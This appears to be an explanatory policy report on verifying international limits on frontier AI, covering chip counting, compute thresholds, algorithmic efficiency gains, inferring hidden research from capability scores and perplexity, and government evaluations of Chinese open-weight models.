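# Monitoring AI capabilities directly instead of counting chips

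## Why counting chips misses gains in efficiency

Direct monitoring of AI capabilities means examining what AI models can do, how their developers trained them and who holds copies. It is a branch of verification, in which one party collects evidence that gives it good reason to be confident that another is keeping to agreed rules. The parties are usually states. The inspecting state examines the inspected state's models, records or sites. Several research groups have drafted agreements under which governments would limit the most advanced AI, but a government is unlikely to keep to such limits for long unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

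Most of these drafts rely on monitoring hardware. Training a single leading AI model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, so an inspecting state could learn a good deal by finding out where the chips are and how they are being used. Chip counting is shorthand for locating AI chips, measuring data centres and watching how their operators use them. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of fewer chips, and a chip count misses these gains. Proposals for direct monitoring are largely a response to this problem.

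### How chip counting would work

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for starting with hardware. Large-scale AI work takes up space and electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can keep chips, unlike ideas, out of a country. Engineers can measure computing power in agreed units, and very few companies make the equipment. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print such chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Inspectors at these few companies' factories could follow each new chip to the data centre that installs it.

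Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Large sites are easier to spot. A facility with 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used as the unit of comparison) draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

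Lawmakers write the corresponding rules in a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is a limit or reporting trigger based on the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required reporting above 10^26 FLOP, but a later order revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

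Drafts of international agreements go beyond reporting and prohibit training above a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten found four drafts that name a figure, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how such a regime would work. States would gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, check that nobody there runs a prohibited training job, track new chips from the factory and let rivals verify all of it. They would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies catastrophic risk from AI, includes this last measure because the rest of the regime fails without it.

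### Getting the same capability from less training

A compute threshold works only as long as training a dangerous model takes a great deal of computing. Each year, algorithmic progress (improvements in methods or data) reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. According to Barnett, a dangerous model trained in a monitored data centre can therefore fall below the threshold, so governments must keep lowering it. He also warns that the same model may eventually need only a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, he writes, governing AI through computing would likely become infeasible.

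Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability without paying for the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose analysis Ansari summarises, describe a company that trains a "teacher" above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that falls below the threshold. A regime that monitored every large training run would at least detect the teacher's training. It would have less evidence if a state distilled a model that a foreign company had trained and put on the market, because the large run would have taken place abroad, perhaps lawfully.

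Further training after the main run also makes models more capable, with little extra computing. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computing would. They estimate that fine-tuning, the most common form, uses around 1% as much computing as the main run, so they advise regulators to leave it out of the count. That was a reasonable shortcut in 2024, but it becomes less reliable as developers devote more computing to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

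The third gap is the computing a developer uses when the model runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they score higher on tests when they run longer. A training total leaves out this computing, though a chip count can sometimes include it. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance needs a great deal of running time, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Ordinary use is harder to detect this way, since a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train.

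### How fast the requirement falls

The published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty. They also measure different things, which accounts for some of the gap.

The figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to estimate how much computing a model needed to predict the text to a set accuracy. The requirement halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The study covers only the main training run, not later training, and ends before reasoning models appeared.

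*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that the training computing needed to reach a given capability score falls about 6x each year. The team scored 179 models on one scale built from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The estimate depends heavily on how much a model gains from extra computing alone, which the team could work out for only three families of models, all made by Meta. One family implied a yearly fall of 4x and another 20x. With all the uncertainty included, the range is 1x to 50x.

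The highest figures, 16x to 60x, come from Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher at MIRI. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and fitted a line through those that had reached a given level with the least training computing so far. His number measures how quickly the minimum computing needed to match an existing capability falls, including the benefits of post-training. This is arguably the more relevant quantity for an inspecting state worried that a rival with few chips could catch up. It is also the easiest to inflate, because a model that learned from a stronger model's outputs looks very efficient if nobody counts the computing used for the stronger model.

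Estimates of efficiency gains could also be too high, because developers adopted better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, and it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. One attempt to correct for this, by Whitfill in 2025, suggests that the progress measured up to 2023 may be overstated by about a factor of ten over the whole period.

### A worked example

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, which is the EU threshold. Suppose also that an H100 delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. One chip then performs roughly 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a developer needs about 3,200 chips to finish training in that time. The table shows how the number of chips falls if the compute requirement falls at a constant rate.

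| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | about 1,070 | about 360 | a little over 3 years |
| 6x | about 540 | about 90 | just under 2 years |
| 16x | about 200 | about 13 | 15 months |
| 60x | about 54 | about 1 | 10 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how much computing a particular dangerous capability takes, trends may not hold at a constant rate, and a single chip has far too little memory to train a large model. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to matter as much as the central figures. After two years, the interval for the 3x estimate allows anything from about 115 to 980 chips, and the range for the 6x estimate runs from no change to a single chip.

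Even the starting cluster of 3,200 H100s would be hard to spot by satellite. It draws about 3.2 megawatts, well under the 10 megawatts at which satellite images become reliable, and one of the sites that Clymer's program missed had exactly that capacity. An inspecting state would have to depend on factory tracking, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for once investigators have traced what they can. A secret project that needed 360 chips would have to divert about one in 2,800 of those. The developer could also halve the number of chips it needs by extending a run from 90 days to 180.

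### Progress that leaves no trace in the hardware

Much of the research behind these gains appears not to need enormous clusters, so a chip count may give no warning that a state is working on them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations that went into the main training runs of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers what hardware each took to develop. A cap of 8 H100 equivalents would still have permitted about half of them. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, trained all their models on a single machine with eight much older chips.

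Barnett acknowledges that the catalogue omits failed experiments, follow-up work that shows whether an idea holds at scale, and everything that closed companies never published, so the research took more hardware than the catalogue shows. Some innovations did need large clusters. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, was developed on the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The median amount of hardware used to develop an innovation has also been doubling each year, and will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028 if that continues. Chip counts may therefore become a better guide to research than they have been, though a cluster of 1,000 is still too small for satellites to detect.

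Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training computing than GPT-4.5, which the company had released about six months earlier. Yet on the common scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4.5 by roughly as much as the frontier gains in a year. Ranking the two by training computing would probably have put them in the wrong order. Part of the gap comes from computing used when the model runs, because GPT-5 was scored in a high-effort setting, but the training total leaves that out too.

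In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold criticises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. To know when to strike, each state must track the other's progress, and the proposal relies on computing, chips and data centres as indicators. Arnold objects that milestones in these three do not by themselves forecast progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. New algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter equally, and satellite images would not reveal them.

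He worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new architecture. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American firms spent on comparable models. Senior US officials said they were surprised. The capability arrived earlier than people tracking hardware expected, and under a policy of pre-emptive sabotage, that kind of mistake could start a conflict. One such surprise does not show that chip counts are useless, however, and DeepSeek still needed many chips.

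### Whether thresholds are still worth having

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the general case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a number fixed in law is, in words Ansari quotes, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Running a model for longer can change how dangerous it is without adding to the computing used to train it, and a small model can be more harmful than a large one.

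Heim and Koessler answered Hooker by name. They concede that the amount of computing used to train a model is a crude proxy for its capability and a cruder one for its risk, but they argue that regulators need some early way to decide which of many models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate training computing with little effort before a run begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to carry out and require a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore think a computing threshold should serve as a first filter, and evaluations should then determine what precautions a developer must take. On this view, Hooker is criticising a use of thresholds that Heim and Koessler also reject.

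Using a compute threshold only as a filter resolves much of the disagreement, but not the question of how fast efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler expect efficiency gains to erode a threshold gradually, leaving time to adjust it. That is plausible if efficiency improves 3x a year, but at 60x a year a law would be out of date before a legislature finished amending it. Their argument also concerns regulators dealing with companies that file reports. A state hiding a model from a rival would not file any, so a filter that catches only declared models is of limited use between adversaries.

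Still, chip counts keep some value even if efficiency improves quickly. Developers with many chips can use better methods too, and the computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. A state that wants the best model in the world will probably still need a very large cluster. But as efficiency improves, small, hidden clusters become able to produce models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help make a weapon or automate AI research.

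Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a different reason for confidence in counting chips. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that earlier work had found. First they replaced the improved components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most changes had improved efficiency by less than 2x each, and all of them together by less than 10x. Then they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers displaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one.

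Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they could reconstruct a gain of 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two innovations, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. Both help mainly in large training runs. If that is right, some of the apparently steady yearly progress comes from bigger budgets getting more out of the same few inventions. The worked example above holds capability fixed, so it should exclude that part of the progress, and the number of chips would fall more slowly than the table shows. A state with little hardware would also gain less from these inventions than one with a lot.

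This is a long extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than any model a treaty would cover, and the results describe the main training run, not distillation or post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the central finding but suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were working towards large scale. Under a cap on computing, they would have good reason to look for methods that work on small clusters. Barnett thinks such a shift is plausible, and it means a treaty could weaken the pattern that makes chip counts look dependable.

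Direct monitoring is still difficult. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) starts from much the same difficulties as Arnold but recommends the opposite remedy. Even developers cannot predict exactly how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a model that has passed competent tests can improve afterwards through further training or better tools. A foreign government would have more trouble judging a model's abilities from a distance. MIRI would therefore set limits earlier, at chip factories and large data centres, where violations are easier to recognise, and accept that the world would lose some benefits of advanced AI. This argument is strongest where states want to stop advanced development altogether, because states that want to allow some models and forbid others have to find out something about the models themselves.

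Researchers have proposed four kinds of direct monitoring. Capability evaluations test what a model can do by giving it questions or tasks. Model registers are official lists where developers must enter their models, with certain facts about each. Audits of training records check a developer's account of how it made a model against the logs, data and intermediate copies left from training. Weight inspections examine the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has these numbers can copy and run the model.

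## Inferring hidden progress from unexplained gains in capability

Capability evaluations can also provide evidence about research that a state has not declared. If a state reports how much computing it used to train a model, and the model performs much better than that amount should allow, something other than the declared computing must have improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this test among 28 mechanisms governments could use to check whether a rival is keeping to limits on AI research.

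### Why the draft agreement limits research as well as chips

Scher works on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which published a draft international agreement in 2025. Barnett based the regime described in the previous section on this draft, which aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence before it can be done safely. The draft combines chip controls with restrictions on research. Scher argues that neither would be enough alone, since developers with limited computing power could still improve their algorithms and data. Each party would therefore have to prohibit and prevent research that is likely to advance frontier AI. The ban might also cover work that would undermine verification, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Companies such as OpenAI could keep selling access to their existing models but could not develop better ones.

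Chip controls make the research limits somewhat easier to enforce. Small experiments are nearly impossible to find, but many ideas that work in them fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need larger clusters, which are easier to detect. Enforcement is also easier because few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can advance the frontier. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If AI systems come to do most of the research, watching people will be much less useful, because anyone with their weights and some unmonitored chips could run many copies.

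The catalogue has eight mechanisms for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for preventing the spread of dangerous models, algorithms and data. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks on code and on what people ask AI models to do.

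Scher lists twelve mechanisms for declared organisations in rough order of priority, and testing models for unexplained gains is eleventh. He thinks it would be useful where inspectors can see little of how a developer works, for instance because governments lack the political will to allow more. An inspecting state would then have to work backwards from the finished model.

### From a surprising score to an efficiency gain

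Scher does not give a formula for the test, but the "Rosetta Stone" method of Ho and colleagues can supply one, although they designed it to study trends in AI. Their first step is to put all models on a single scale. One benchmark cannot do this, because weak models all score close to zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score close to full marks on an easy one. Ho and colleagues connect the benchmarks through models that took several of them, using this equation:

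score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 published and in-house scores gives estimates of C, D and α. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, and the best available models have gained about 0.55 points a year.

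The second step relates capability to training computing:

C = k ln F + b

F is the number of FLOP used in training, and k is how much capability rises as computing grows. The term b covers everything else that affects capability, including algorithms and data. An inspecting state could use the equation as follows.

1. The inspected state declares F for a new model.
2. Inspectors predict the model's capability from F, using values of k and b from models trained before the agreement.
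3. They test the model and place it on the scale.
4. They subtract the prediction from the result and treat any excess, r, as a sign that b has risen because someone has found better methods.

An analyst can then convert the excess into computing. A tenfold rise in F adds s = k ln 10 points, or about 0.39 using Ho and colleagues' average value for k of 0.168. A model that scores r points above prediction therefore performs as if its developer had used 10^(r/s) times the declared computing, and this factor is the implied efficiency gain.

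Suppose inspectors know of a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train and scores 1.00. A rival declares a new model that took 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors expect ten times the compute to add 0.39 points, for a score of 1.39, but the model scores 1.69. The excess is 0.30 points, and 10^(0.30/0.39) is about 6, so the developer seems to have become six times as efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary algorithmic progress adds almost exactly this much capability in a year, so the excess is roughly what a developer would gain by ignoring the research ban for that long.

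The implied efficiency gain is sensitive to small errors in the test result. An error of 0.1 points, which is less than the 0.14-point gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, changes the gain by a factor of 1.8. The slope is also uncertain, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 points per tenfold increase in computing across the three families of Meta models that Ho and colleagues used. The table shows the implied gain for different assumed test results and slopes.

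| Points added by ten times the computing | True score 1.59 | True score 1.69 | True score 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.9x | 3.2x | 5.2x |
| 0.39 (average) | 3.4x | 6.1x | 11x |
| 0.28 | 14x | 31x | 72x |

A gain of 1.9x might only reflect a well-run training job, while 72x would be a major breach. The range is so wide partly because the calculation uses the slope twice, first in the prediction and then in the conversion to computing. Inspectors could avoid the first use by comparing the new model with a known model trained with the same amount of computing. An excess of 0.30 points would then imply a gain of between 4.5x and 12x, before accounting for error in the tests. Inspectors could establish that the new model was better than the old one without using the slope.

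Hidden progress also becomes easier for inspectors to detect over time, because the gains from banned research accumulate while testing errors stay about the same size from year to year. Three years of ordinary algorithmic progress would produce an excess of about 0.9 points, which would be hard to dismiss as noise. But by then the developer would need only about one two-hundredth of the original compute to reach the same capability, so the test results would be clearest only after a compute threshold had lost most of its effectiveness.

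### What else could explain the excess

Even a perfectly measured excess has several possible causes. The developer may have used six times as much computing as it declared, on chips that inspectors never found, which would produce the same score as a sixfold improvement in algorithms. Both would break the draft agreement, but inspectors would have to look for hidden data centres in the first case and hidden research in the second.

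Better training data would also raise the score, and it might be legal. Scher expects it to be hard to define which data improvements an agreement forbids. Distillation would also produce an excess, because the declared total leaves out the stronger model's training. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. Inspectors could do the same only if developers told them which models were distilled, and a developer hiding something would have good reason not to tell them.

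Sometimes scores rise without a real gain in capability. If test questions leak into the training data, a model can remember answers that it could not have worked out. Scores also depend on the prompt, the tools and how long the model may run, so inspectors who test the new model more generously than the old one will exaggerate the gain. Inspectors who relied on programming tests could also mistake a developer's emphasis on code for a general advance. Claude models, for example, do better on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, than Ho and colleagues' single scale predicts, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images.

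The prediction may also be wrong. Scher warns that researchers still have no strong basis for predicting what a model will be able to do from what went into it. Ho and colleagues assume that computing adds the same amount of capability at every scale, but they did not have enough data to test this in detail. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that the assumption may be false. If it is, the method would be least reliable when inspectors had to extrapolate from small models to a much larger one.

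Recent history gives some support to this approach. Ho and colleagues projected the capability trend through September 2024 forward and found that it would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. These models were a real advance in methods, and the comparison with past trends picked up their effect. But when the team searched the data for the point at which progress accelerated, the best fit was April 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. The scores could therefore be used to detect a change, but not to date it reliably or identify its cause.

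All of this assumes that the developer cooperates honestly. A developer with better algorithms could underperform on purpose or overstate the computing it used. In the worked example, a state that claimed 6×10^24 FLOP for its model would raise the prediction by 0.30 points and make the excess disappear. Chip counts could expose the claim if the state did not have enough chips for such a large run, and a compute threshold would limit how much it could claim. But a state with spare chips could run them on useless work for a few weeks and show inspectors the electricity bills. A score that matches the prediction is therefore weak evidence that a developer has made no secret progress.

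The test also requires access to the model, which a state could prevent by submitting an older model in place of its best one or by hiding the whole project. Scher accepts that the method cannot work when development is entirely secret, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research restrictions in general. The method could still work before public release if the agreement gave inspectors early access.

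### The cost of a false alarm

For these reasons Scher concludes that test results cannot be definitive evidence of a violation and can only show that further investigation is needed. Their usefulness depends on how often they wrongly suggest a violation and on what an investigation involves.

Ho and colleagues estimated the error rate of a related test, which looks for a sudden acceleration in capability. In artificial data where the pace of progress doubled, the test found the change within two to three months when noise was moderate. In artificial data with no acceleration, the test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the amount of noise and the period covered. They recommend using the test alongside other evidence to flag cases for further study.

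If a test for hidden research had the same error rate, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose inspectors examine 100 models, of which 10 contain banned improvements, and the test catches 9 of the 10. At a false-alarm rate of 38%, it would also flag about 34 of the 90 models without banned improvements, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. Even at 14%, more than half of the alarms would be false. The share of false alarms would fall if violations were common, but few states would stay in an agreement that their rivals regularly broke.

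A false alarm would harm both states. To show that its model improved because of better data, a developer in the accused state might have to reveal how it collected and filtered that data, which is some of the information it would most like to keep from competitors. Other governments would take the accusing state's next accusation less seriously. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to Scher. There may be several reasons for that, but it suggests that an agreement should not depend on states making formal accusations whenever a score looks odd. A false alarm would do more harm under a policy such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, where states could respond to suspected progress with sabotage.

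Inspectors could reduce false alarms by investigating only models that scored at least 0.5 points above prediction, since ordinary testing errors would seldom produce an excess that large. But a developer could then become almost 20 times as efficient without being investigated, a gain that would take about twenty months at the usual rate of algorithmic progress. A project that needed 3,200 chips at the start would need about 160 by the end. It might be more practical to respond to a small excess with private, low-effort steps, such as repeating the tests or asking the developer for an explanation, and to save inspections for cases where other intelligence also suggested hidden progress.

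### What OpenAI's perplexity figures would show a rival

Developers also track their progress by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. They normally keep these figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and agree on limits they will not cross until they can better monitor their models. He acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

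The figures are the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's base models, which have been through the main training run but not the later stages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 40% on a typical step. A later model that scored about 0.76, or 47% on the same assumption, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

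The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. It fell further again for a model OpenAI had not released. From the whole series, a foreign government could conclude that the main training run had started to improve quickly and that OpenAI had something better than its public products. An inspecting state that could test only released models would have learned this later.

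Perplexity would also make the prediction step easier, because the main training run is directly designed to reduce it. But inspectors would still need to know how much computing each model took, because perplexity alone does not show whether a gain came from better methods or more computing. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI systems automating the work.

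A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains developers make after the main training run. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score on Ho and colleagues' scale rose by 1.05 points, nearly two years' worth of progress at the frontier, while perplexity hardly changed. A rival that watched only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's admission that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. He also notes that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A formula with a fixed slope would then underestimate the most advanced models.

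In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity leaves out. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used each one's release date and its base model's perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' scale. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued if perplexity had stayed fixed. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed companies, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed them to put all their effort into later training.

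The figures are also hard to compare and easy to manipulate. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result, and thezvi notes that OpenAI's series may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A developer facing a limit could make its model's perplexity look worse than it should. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

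Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same hidden code and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokens. A rival state would need to see the test text and the probabilities the base model assigns to each token, but a public chatbot that returns only finished answers doesn't reveal either of them.

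## Testing a rival's published models without its consent

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so a foreign government can run a copy on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes. Two Western agencies have published results from such tests: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and July 2026 they reported on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

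### How the tests work

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI tested a model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not read the questions, block them or substitute a weaker model.

Testing published models is the least intrusive form of direct monitoring. It needs no treaty, because the developer already lets anyone download the model. Inspectors don't visit the other country or see anything its developers have kept secret. If Z.ai weakened its published weights to mislead CAISI, its customers would get the weaker model too. That discourages cheating, but less so for abilities that few customers need, such as breaking into computer networks.

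CAISI combines the results into a single capability score using nearly the same equation as Ho and colleagues, except that it assumes the chance of success rises equally steeply with capability for every task. It scales the score so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. To express a gap in months, it finds the American model with about the same capability and compares the two release dates.

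The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended and, for mathematics, a prompt Z.ai had written. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, but anyone with the weights can remove them, so a determined user could get more out of GLM-5.2 than CAISI did.

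### How far behind the models are

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the first results in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored higher on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was also weakest on the most practical tasks. In CAISI's tests, it scored 83.8% on graduate-level science questions, close to the 86.9% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. An inspecting state that tested only scientific knowledge would have thought the two models nearly equal.

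In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for the newer GPT-5.5. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solved a task half the time, V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time.

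DeepSeek's technical report had rated V4 Pro as equal to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, V4 Pro scored 74%, five points below Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44%, 16 points below Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 similarly scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 42% on PortBench.

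One explanation is that the Chinese developers had trained their models on the public questions, or on very similar ones. The scores may also differ because the two tests involve different work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs reported faults in existing software, while in PortBench it rewrites a tool in another programming language. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

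The British study, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight for a security expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

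AISI also used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The Last Ones, the range it describes in detail, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few ranges, and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than ignorance of hacking.

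AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months from both kinds of test, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly smaller. AISI also warned against applying the estimate to abilities other than cyber. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support the warning, because the model was about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.

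| Model | Tester and abilities tested | Performs about as well as | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, its own choice of benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
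| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

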